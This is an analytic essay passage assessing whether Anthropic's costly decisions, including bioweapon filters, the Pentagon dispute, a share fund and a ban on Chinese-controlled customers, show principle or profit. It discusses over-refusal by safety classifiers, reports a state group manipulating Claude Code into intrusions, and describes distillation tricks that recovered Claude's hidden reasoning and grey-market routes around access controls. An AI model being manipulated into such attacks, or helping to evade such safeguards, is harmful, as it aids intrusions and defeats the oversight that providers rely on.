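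The limited release also benefited Anthropic by giving it a very good way to rebuild its relations with the federal government. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, the government had been trying for five weeks to drive the company out of federal work. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before any outsiders got Mythos. It later gave government partners access and spent substantial resources on securing critical software at no charge to national security customers. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, in talks the court record describes as "productive and constructive". Around the same time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model.

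Fear of liability may also have contributed to the delay. A company that sold a powerful hacking tool to anyone who wanted it could expect lawsuits after the first big attack, and Anthropic tells investors that there may be no single insurer able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Running a large new model may also have been expensive while chips were scarce. These are reasonable business motives, and they would have justified some delay, but it is harder to say whether they would have justified this much. If Amodei is right about Anthropic's lead, no rival had a comparable model in February, so nobody can check what a less cautious company would have done with one.

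By 14 June, after Anthropic's release that month, the Commerce Department had put export controls on the company's latest models, limiting their sale abroad. Anthropic had long supported export controls on AI chips. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported a senior administration official's explanation that Anthropic had reacted badly to concerns about Fable 5 and that its "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

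Any foreign sales Anthropic lost this way are no evidence of good motives, since it didn't choose to lose them. The official's charge is more relevant. If it is accurate, Anthropic waited months for better safeguards and was then careless about the remaining weaknesses, so the delay would deserve less credit. The charge should be treated with caution, because the official belonged to an administration that Anthropic was suing, and in August a judge found that this administration had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The official may still be right about the security flaw.

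### The biological safeguards

The filters that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons cost the company money every day, but they get much less attention than Project Glasswing, which it announced by name.

A filter of this kind is usually a separate AI model, called a classifier. It reads each request, and often the main model's answer, and estimates how likely the exchange is to help someone make a weapon. The company sets a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask about the same virus in almost the same words.

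Dangerous requests are also very rare, which makes the trade worse than most people would guess.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. Even if it catches every dangerous request, it blocks about 1,000 harmless ones for each dangerous one. If it catches only 90% of dangerous requests, it blocks about 1,100 harmless ones for each one it catches.

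The filter won't block harmless requests evenly across fields. If biology makes up 5% of the traffic, or 5,000 requests, and nearly all the mistakes happen there, biologists have about one request in five wrongly blocked, while accountants never notice the filter. This is probably why biologists are the ones who joke about Anthropic's strictness.

Anthropic researchers Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that one version of the filters raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. With that increase in refusals, the filter in the example would stop about 380 harmless requests for each dangerous one. The extra computing may matter more to a company that is short of chips.

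Amodei justifies the filters by citing worrying results from uplift trials. In these trials, one group gets a model, a control group gets only the internet, and experts grade each group's plans for something dangerous. In the trial Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people with the model scored about two and a half times as high as the control group on plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The company said it could not rule out that the model needed stricter protection, and it switched the filters on as a precaution. Someone with a good written plan may still be unable to make a working weapon, since much of the difficulty is in the laboratory. The result supports having a filter but doesn't show where to set the threshold. For information about the possible bioweapons attempts Anthropic had blocked, Amodei referred Calvin to the company's report on such threats,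 published a few weeks earlier.

A company can reduce the cost by checking who its users are and loosening the restrictions for those it trusts. The court order in the Pentagon case describes a similar case. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable in a way that suited the agency's mission and expertise, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. Such vetting keeps large, well-known customers. It probably does less to keep a small biotechnology company or a graduate student, who may just switch to another model.

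Of the four cases, this one allows the best comparison with rivals. A profit-seeking company would want some protection, because a biological attack planned with its chatbot could ruin it. But OpenAI and Google face the same danger. If Amodei is right that some rivals use Anthropic's strictness to win customers from it, the market does not reward protection at Anthropic's level, and the extra strictness is a sacrifice. This argument is weaker because the claim about rivals comes from Amodei himself.

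Anthropic's filters also hamper work that Amodei has reason to care about, since the customers they annoy most are doing the kind of medical research that drew him to AI.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses".

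Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei explained why in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said today's AI is "nowhere near reliable enough" for weapons that fire without any human involvement, and that an army of drones under one person's control would raise hard questions about who could refuse an order. As an example of surveillance, he described the government buying data collected by private firms and analysing it in bulk with AI. He said this is legal only because it wasn't useful before AI and the law has not caught up.

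The refusal was narrow. Amodei said Anthropic accepted 98% or 99% of what the military wanted to do and was "not categorically against" autonomous weapons. As far as he knew, nobody in the government had ever run into either of the two limits. The limits were only contract terms, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If he refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. The government might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly on the 26th that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

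The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Applied literally, his order could have stopped Anthropic from running its models at all, because Amazon and Google supply both the military and Anthropic's computing power.

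#### What the refusal cost

Until the ultimatum, Anthropic risked little money by refusing. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, when Anthropic was already taking in some $2 billion a quarter. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so he had evidently accepted that he might lose the contract. From 24 February he knew that refusing could cost Anthropic far more, so the last three days are much more informative about its motives than the months of negotiation before them.

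Estimates of the damage differ, and everyone who gave one had a reason to overstate or understate it. In the CBS interview, Amodei, who was speaking to nervous customers, called the impact of the designation "fairly small" and said "we will be fine" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’*). In court, where it had to show harm, Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars".

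Amodei's statement and the estimate given in court conflict less than they appear to. Amodei was describing the designation alone, which he thought covered only work on military contracts, and he distinguished it from Hegseth's broader threat. The estimate assumed that Anthropic would lose all business with federal agencies and defence contractors.

Anthropic lost less than it might have, because on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the measures while the case went on. Before that, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Seven months later, Anthropic still told investors in its filing for the share sale that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm"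 however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

#### The two courts

Anthropic is fighting the designation in two courts because the government relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had imposed penalties without first giving the company a proper chance to respond. She also found the designation arbitrary and contrary to the law the government had invoked.

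Her reasoning rested largely on how the officials had behaved. A few days before Hegseth called Anthropic a danger to national security, he had considered declaring it essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after he signed the formal designation, his under secretary wrote to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". The government's lawyers also dropped the claim that Anthropic could access Claude once the military was running it, and argued instead that the department could no longer trust the company.

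Four weeks later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted a similar argument about trust in the separate case, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform certain national security tasks. The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work.

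Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. Morse expects this because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

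#### Whether profit explains it

A company interested only in profit would very probably have signed. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. No user had ever reached the two limits, so conceding them would have had almost no operational effect, yet Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep them.

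Anthropic is unlikely to have defied the administration for the publicity, as a cynic might suggest. The publicity surely helped with some customers and recruits, and 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief on Anthropic's side. But for this to have been the motive, Amodei would have had to expect the publicity to be worth more than the federal market, the goodwill of every defence contractor and possibly the company's access to computing power, and few chief executives would take that risk for the sake of the brand. Pride might be a better alternative explanation than profit. In a message to staff on the day of the break, which later leaked, Amodei called the safety terms that OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater".

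The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence on Amodei's list that Anthropic will accept a large loss for a principle. But that principle was about surveillance and weapons, and Calvin had asked whether Anthropic would slow down or bind itself when its own models became dangerous. A company could stand firm on surveillance and weapons and still fail to do that.

### The public benefit fund

The last item on Amodei's list was a pledge of shares that Anthropic had announced three days before his post. On Sunday 18 October, two days after Politico published the draft bill, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular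 groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic promised that none of the shares would pay for lobbying or political giving.

According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the announcement with the stock-market filing, Anthropic put about 847 million shares into the fund. At the $83 a share that investors paid in November, those shares would be worth about $70 billion.

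The details are less impressive, because the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Until the board approves a governance structure, the board decides what the fund pays out and to whom, and the fund may sell the shares as well as give them away. For accounting purposes, the shares do not count as outstanding while the subsidiary holds them. Anthropic has in effect transferred the shares to itself, and its other shareholders will sacrifice nothing unless the fund starts giving money away.

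The rule for adding shares is also looser than the announcement suggested. The board doesn't have to add any, but it "may, in its discretion" add as much as 2% once the closing price has been above a milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days and the ten-day average is also above it. Each milestone is 50% above the one before, starting from the offer price. At an offer price of $83, the first three milestones are about $125, $187 and $280 a share, and reaching them could take the fund to roughly 7%, 9% and 11%.

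EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted on the day of Amodei's reply that stockholders hadn't yet approved the plan and that Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support. Five days later, Anthropic wrote in its filing that it had already contributed the shares, but didn't mention a vote.

The share sale is a likelier influence on the timing of the pledge than a leak two days earlier, because a promise to share the gains is most useful to a company just before its founders and staff become very rich in public. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, reported the pledge alongside a record-breaking share sale and growing public hostility to AI. Anthropic (2026) had confidentially submitted a draft of its filing to the regulator on 1 June, so it had been preparing to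 sell shares for more than four months. The plan involves a new subsidiary and 5% of the company, so it can't have been a response to the leak, though the leak may have affected the choice of day.

Anthropic says that technology companies commonly give their executives larger and larger stock awards as the share price rises, and that it is directing this equity to the public instead. If Amodei and his colleagues did forgo such awards, that would be a substantial personal sacrifice.

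Older commitments are better evidence than the fund. Anthropic's headline figure of roughly 20% of its shares for the public good includes the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stakes and a programme in which the company matches shares that employees promise to charity. The founders made their pledge when they started the company, which then had no revenue and little reputation to protect. About half the staff take part in the matching programme, and the accounts already include $541 million for it in 2025, about 4% of operating expenses. Both commitments are evidence of generosity, which is somewhat different from caution, because someone could sincerely intend to give away a fortune and still take reckless risks in making it.

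### After the share sale

Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October and completed the sale on 20 November. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the total at nearly $120 billion. That includes a $26 billion private sale to seven technology companies, several of which supply Anthropic with chips or computing power. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion.

About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks, among them that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also tells investors that misaligned behaviour by the models it uses internally could undermine its own safety research, and that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline. These warnings probably don't show that Anthropic will give up money to be honest. Companies that sell shares in America have a strong legal reason to list every danger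 they can think of, because shareholders can sue over the ones they leave out. Anthropic had also been saying most of this publicly for years.

The voting rules matter more for future sacrifices. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. That vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees appoint their own successors, elects the other four. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but have no vote on general matters. If the board decides to delay a profitable model, disappointed investors can sell their shares but cannot replace the directors who made the decision. Anthropic therefore could not convincingly blame outside investors if it became less cautious. Founders often want control for selfish reasons too, so the arrangement does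 not prove good intentions.

Zinner reports that Anthropic has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is well above the $500 billion in Calvin's list. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter to about $16.8 billion, or around $67 billion a year at that rate. The money from the share sale comfortably covers the first year's bills, but paying the rest depends on growth that a long delay in releasing a model could interrupt. Holding back its best model for four months would therefore cost Anthropic far more in 2027 than it did in the spring of 2026, which would make it much stronger evidence of the company's motives.

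## Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic loses sales every year by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, whereas it loses sales only once when it delays a release. The refusal is part of its terms of service and began as a simpler rule based on customers' locations.

Anthropic keeps a list of countries and regions where it offers its services, and China isn't on it. Under its March 2024 terms for businesses that use Claude through Google's cloud, customers and their users "may only use the Services in the countries and regions Anthropic currently supports" (Anthropic, 2024). RTÉ reported that the list also left out Russia, North Korea and Iran. But a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in a supported country such as Singapore, and the subsidiary could sign up like any other local business.

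On 4 September 2025 Anthropic tried to close that route. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bans organisations that are controlled, through their ownership, from places where its products are not permitted, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Indirect ownership means holding the shares through other companies. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, the change took effect immediately. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups it could affect.

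Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad may be unable to resist that pressure even if its staff want to. Chinese-owned companies could also use Claude to improve their own AI and compete with American and allied firms.

Amodei can count the refusal as a sacrifice because no law required Anthropic to go this far. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* deal with export law and sanctions in a separate clause, so Anthropic would refuse to sell to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore even if the sale were legal.

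### What "sales to China" can mean

People use the phrase for at least four different things, and Anthropic's terms treat them differently:

| What happens | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| Anthropic sells to a customer in China | Forbidden under the older rule about location |
| Anthropic sells to a Chinese-owned company in another country | Allowed until September 2025, forbidden since then if China-based owners control the company |
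| A cloud provider sells access to Claude to a Chinese-controlled company | Forbidden in the same way as a direct sale |
| Somebody uses Claude in breach of the terms | Unauthorised, though Anthropic may still receive money for it |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Under the September 2024 terms for Amazon's cloud (Anthropic, 2024), the customer makes an agreement with Anthropic itself, so Anthropic can impose conditions on businesses that have never bought from it directly. Anyone else who wants to resell Claude needs Anthropic's approval.

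Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* allow individuals to use its services only in supported regions, but the September 2025 announcement is about organisations and their owners. The announcement does not stop a Chinese citizen who lives in Paris from subscribing to Claude.

If an engineer in China hides her location and pays for a subscription, Anthropic in a sense has revenue from China. But it hasn't made a "deal", the word used in the Fox News photo caption.

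### How the ownership test works

Suppose a Chinese manufacturer owns 60% of a software company in Singapore. Anthropic won't sell to the software company because the manufacturer's stake is above 50%. The software company's business and conduct make no difference, so Anthropic would refuse even if all its employees lived in Singapore and its only customers were Malaysian hotels.

A joint venture owned half by a Chinese company and half by a German one is harder to classify. The Chinese share isn't more than 50%, but majority ownership is only one instance of the control from China that the ban covers. If the Chinese partner appoints the chief executive or has a casting vote on the board, Anthropic could still refuse the sale. If the partners have equal powers, each can block decisions but neither can force one through, and Anthropic would have to judge whether a veto amounts to control.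 American sanctions law is stricter here, because the Treasury's threshold is 50% *or more*.

Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a startup in Ireland. The Shenzhen company's economic share of the startup, meaning its claim on the profits, is 60% × 60% = 36%. If Anthropic measured indirect ownership by multiplying the stakes, the startup would fall below the 50% threshold. Two equal stakes would each have to exceed about 71% (the square root of one half) for their product to exceed 50%.

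But the Shenzhen company can outvote the other owners of the Singapore company, which can outvote the other owners of the startup. The Shenzhen company therefore decides who runs the startup, despite having only a 36% claim on its profits. The Treasury also follows majority stakes through each company in the chain when it applies sanctions. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify how to calculate ownership, but the startup is plainly controlled from China, so the broader ban should apply whichever method Anthropic uses.

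The threshold depends on where the parent company has its headquarters. This is sensible, because many Chinese technology groups are registered in places like the Cayman Islands and could otherwise claim not to be Chinese. But the threshold doesn't cover businesses without a parent company. If Chinese founders personally own a startup and have moved its head office to Singapore, no company headquartered in China owns any of it. Anthropic would have to rely on the broader wording about control, and the founders' nationality alone hardly proves control from China.

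### What the rule cost

When Anthropic announced the change, an executive told the *Financial Times* that it would cost the company in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). In its February 2026 public statement on the dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wrote that it had forgone "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The second figure sounds somewhat larger. Growing demand for Claude may explain the difference, but Anthropic also had a reason to choose the more impressive phrase, because it was trying to persuade the public of its patriotism.

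Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, gave the company's revenue as a $7 billion "run rate", the current pace of sales projected over a full year. If the rule cost $300 million a year, the loss would have been a little over 4% of that. This is noticeable, but the run rate had grown by $6 billion in nine months, so about two weeks of growth would have replaced it.

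The same $300 million is less than half a percent of the roughly $67 billion a year that Anthropic was taking in by the third quarter of 2026. This comparison probably understates the cost, because sales to Chinese-controlled companies would have grown too. If they had stayed at 4% of the total, Anthropic would now be giving up nearly $3 billion a year.

Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, since Anthropic pays for the computing power each customer uses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. The margin on an additional customer is probably higher, because research costs don't rise with each sale. But if Anthropic was already selling nearly all its computing power, it could offer the capacity these companies would have used to other customers and lose very little.

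The stock-market filing of October 2026 is of limited help in estimating the cost of the sales rule. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) draws seven main points from the filing's passages on China, and none gives a figure for that cost. Anthropic does warn investors that future American laws could stop it from serving customers "associated with China" and so shrink its market. This group is much larger than companies under Chinese control, and could include a European carmaker with a Chinese minority shareholder. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so they would lose these customers too.

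This was a moderate sacrifice, judged by what Anthropic expected to lose when it made the decision. The expected loss was far smaller than the billions the company risked in the Pentagon dispute, and the company was growing fast enough to absorb it. The loss was fairly certain, whereas Anthropic could hope to win its argument with the Pentagon.

### Whether Anthropic is the only company with such a rule

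Anthropic claims it was the first frontier company to adopt such a rule and is still the only one. Whether this is true depends on how the claim is worded. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei called Anthropic the only frontier company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies. Taken literally, this was too broad. Free Malaysia Today noted that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, and a company that doesn't sell in China already restricts sales to most Chinese-controlled companies.

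Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, was more careful when he testified to a Senate subcommittee that December. He claimed only that no other frontier company excluded both users in restricted regions and companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned from those regions (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

The claim to have been first has some outside support. A commentator quoted by AFP in the Daily Tribune (2025) said no major US AI company had previously imposed "a formal, public prohibition of this kind". Rivals may still have turned such customers away privately.

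Anthropic's claim to be the only frontier company that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies rests mainly on its own word. The company repeated the claim in July 2026, but OpenAI or Google could have added an ownership clause to its contracts since then without announcing it. A list of supported countries wouldn't count as an ownership clause, since a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still buy. The claim is probably true, because a rival with an ownership rule would have had good reason to advertise it in Washington, but it remains unconfirmed for October 2026.

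If the claim is true, it is awkward for Amodei's broader argument, which he made to Calvin, that Anthropic raises standards because rivals copy what it does. Anthropic adopted this policy publicly and no law requires it, but by the company's own account no rival had copied it after thirteen months. That makes it hard for Anthropic to take pride both in leading others by example and in still being the only company with the policy.

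### The workarounds of July 2026

Anthropic can check a customer's location fairly easily, since it can see where requests come from and which bank the payments come from. Neither shows who owns the customer. A company in Singapore with a local bank account looks much the same whether its parent company is in China or Sweden, so Anthropic has to rely on company records, what customers disclose and suspicious patterns of use.

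Anthropic's contract gives it some ways to enforce the policy. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use Claude. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end a contract for a breach, but it can suspend an account immediately if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the rules on supported regions.

These powers proved insufficient. In early July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several Chinese companies were using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, without permission. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) summarises the main findings. Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, had gained access "through workarounds". ByteDance, which founded TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries to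 reach Claude through Microsoft's cloud.

Anthropic had adopted the ownership rule to stop Chinese-controlled companies from getting access through foreign subsidiaries, and ten months later some were still doing it. A cloud provider usually knows much more about its customers than Anthropic does, so the rule works only as well as the provider's checks. When employees use personal subscriptions, their employer never appears as a customer, and Anthropic has no ownership to examine. Anthropic also kept some of the revenue it says it gave up, through these subscriptions, though nobody outside the company can tell how much.

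Anthropic already verified users and blocked payments from Chinese banks. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, also reported that the company responded to the reports by stepping up detection. Anthropic said it was working with partners to find and ban accounts, and it targeted services that relay requests from China through accounts abroad. It also said that it explicitly prohibits using Claude in unsupported regions and helping others do so.

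### Beijing's warning about Claude Code

One of Anthropic's detection methods caused a separate dispute. At about the same time, the company confirmed that it had put hidden code into Claude Code to track users' locations. Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*, reports that the code was meant to stop illicit distillation, the training of another model on Claude's answers.

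On 8 July a cybersecurity platform run by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that Claude Code posed "a serious threat" to Chinese users. It objected to a monitoring mechanism that could send sensitive information to a remote server without the user's consent. It advised developers to uninstall versions from April to late June or upgrade to a newer version without that mechanism.

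Anthropic replied that users in China had never been authorised to use Claude Code. This is correct under its terms, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because secretly tracking people's locations can be wrong even if some of them shouldn't have the software. Authorised customers in other countries presumably ran the same hidden code.

The ministry's advice was also a little odd, because a developer in China could follow it by upgrading the tool instead of uninstalling it and still be in breach of Anthropic's terms. The ministry evidently assumed that Chinese developers use the tool. Constantin (2026), in *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*, reports that they use it widely, although Anthropic doesn't officially sell it there.

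Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused in June of copying its models, ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's tools from 10 July. If the staff obeyed, the order did more to keep Claude out of Alibaba than Anthropic's own rule had. Meanwhile, two US House committees, worried about American dependence on Chinese models, were investigating American companies that build on them, and had written to Airbnb and to Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

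### Objections and replies

The July reports support the objection that the rule doesn't work. Anthropic partly concedes this in its filing. According to Zhou's summary, the company tells investors that its compliance measures have not always been effective and that third parties have circumvented its controls. The filing also describes a cyberattack that Anthropic discovered in September 2025, the month it announced the ownership rule. Anthropic concluded with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-supported group had manipulated Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. If Anthropic is right, the attack supports its fears about misuse but also shows that a contract does little to stop determined attackers.

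A rule that companies can evade can still be useful, depending on what it is meant to prevent. A company can use borrowed accounts to help its engineers write code, but building a public product on them would be reckless because Anthropic could cut off access at any moment. Chhabra, whose testimony was mainly about chips, also argued briefly that America should not fuel the spread of "CCP-controlled AI platforms and applications" with its own frontier models. The rule probably does make that much harder. It is less effective against copying, because someone who only wants to collect Claude's answers doesn't need a lasting account.

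Another objection is that the rule punishes companies for who owns them, not for anything they have done. Anthropic answers that the danger comes from what the Chinese state can demand of the parent company, whatever the subsidiary's intentions. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but majority ownership is only a rough guide to the danger. The rule excludes a harmless Chinese-owned software company in Singapore, yet an American company with a large office in Shanghai faces some of the same legal pressure and can buy Claude for its staff outside China.

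Anthropic could have excluded only the firms that the Department of War had designated as Chinese Military Companies, along with their subsidiaries. It noted in its February statement that some of the firms it cut off had this designation. This narrower rule would be fairer to ordinary businesses, but it would miss any company that the government had not yet examined, and Anthropic can't easily investigate thousands of customers' ties to the Chinese state on its own.

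The rule may also protect Anthropic from competition. The company more or less admits this in its announcement, which lists competition with American and allied firms among the dangers. Its contract already forbids every customer to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. The ownership rule lets Anthropic exclude the companies it thinks most likely to break that promise before they can do so. At 2026 sales, the rule would pay for itself if it kept Chinese competitors from taking about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue. At the sales of late 2025, it would have had to protect about 4%, so it was much less clear that the rule was worthwhile financially.

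Anthropic gained politically from the rule too. Amodei cited it in October 2025 while assuring the Trump administration that Anthropic shared its goals, and the company cited it again in its argument with the Pentagon. But OpenAI and Google had as much reason to fear Chinese competitors and to please Washington, and if Anthropic's claim about them is true, neither thought an ownership rule was worth the lost sales. This suggests that Anthropic either valued the security benefit more or was more worried about Chinese companies copying its models.

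Some critics of restrictions in general worry that they push customers towards Chinese models. AFP's report on the September announcement noted that the absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products had spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies like Alibaba and Baidu. Fortune (2026) reported a similar concern from the cloud analyst David Linthicum in June, after the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models and the company temporarily suspended all access to them. He worried that foreign customers who had lost access might drift towards domestic suppliers, which China also has. He was discussing the government's order, but a company that Anthropic refuses to serve faces the same choice.

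Chhabra answered that selling to China wouldn't keep it dependent on America for long. In his view, the Chinese government wants independence from foreign technology whatever America does, and would use American products only until Chinese ones were good enough. He compared this to 5G networks, where he thinks Western suppliers filled the gaps in China's technology until Chinese companies were strong enough to displace those suppliers. This argument is persuasive for ByteDance and Alibaba, because both were already building their own models. It is less persuasive for a Chinese-owned hotel chain in Thailand, which has no plans to build an AI model and will buy one from another company.

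The hotel chain's alternative supplier need not be Chinese. If OpenAI has no ownership rule, the chain can probably buy from it, and Anthropic's refusal changes only which American company gets the money. This makes the worry about Chinese models less serious, but it also reduces the rule's benefit. For ordinary customers outside China, most of the security benefit depends on other frontier companies adopting the same rule.

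Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he finds the premise behind the policy, that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

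The sales rule doesn't depend on all of that premise. Someone who doubts that a Chinese lead would be catastrophic could still think it unwise to supply a powerful hacking tool to companies that must cooperate with Chinese intelligence. Bauschard's last question is harder to dismiss, because Amodei's plan for pacing frontier AI development ends with an agreement between democratic governments and China. Zarkesh, the former employee, thinks Anthropic's hawkishness has already hampered cooperation. Refusing to sell is only mildly hawkish compared with calling for a lasting American lead, and the Chinese government may not mind it very much, because it wants its companies to use Chinese technology anyway.

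## Copying Claude through its answers, and selling chips to China

A Chinese AI company that can't buy Claude openly can still learn from it by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Amodei wants the US government to act against this and to keep advanced AI chips out of China. He thinks the problems are linked, because copying helps Chinese companies catch up despite having fewer chips, and a shortage of chips limits how much they can copy. Support for chip controls is sixth on the list he gave Calvin.

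### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the one that learns from it the student. A company that wants to distil Claude needs a student that can already write reasonably well. It then takes four steps:

1. It collects a large number of prompts, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to Claude and saves the answers.
3. It throws out the bad answers.
4. It trains the student to give the remaining answers to the same prompts.

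In the last step, the student assigns a probability to each word that could come next, and training raises the probability of the word Claude used. The usual measure of error is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the student gave to Claude's word. Raising *p* from 10% to 50% reduces the error from about 2.3 to about 0.7. Over billions of words, the student learns much of how Claude plans a task and checks its work.

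Claude can also grade the student's own attempts, and the student learns by trial and error which ones score well. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of using Claude as a grader.

The most valuable answers include the reasoning that led to them. Anthropic therefore shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning and a coded reference its system uses to find the full version later in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot, saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning in new conversations.

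Distillation differs from stealing a model's weights, the billions of numbers that contain what it has learned. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model and never needs to contact Anthropic again, while a distiller gets only an imitation and needs a model and chips of its own to make it.

The difference from ordinary use is less clear. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and a distiller's prompt can look innocent. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Such prompts were suspicious because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Fortune (2026) pointed out in February that the boundary with standard industry practice is blurred. Anthropic's contract forbids customers to train competing models on Claude, so large-scale copying plainly breaches it. It is less certain whether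 such copying breaks the law, and in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, Anthropic asks for legislation to clarify that it does.

### Why refusing to sell doesn't stop it

A ban on sales works only against customers who identify themselves. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a large grey market that sells Claude to people in China. Some businesses register accounts in bulk, and others supply foreign phone numbers or fake identity documents. If Anthropic demands a live identity check, agents may travel to poor countries and recruit people to pass it. Relay services known as "transfer stations" then forward requests from China and hide where they came from.

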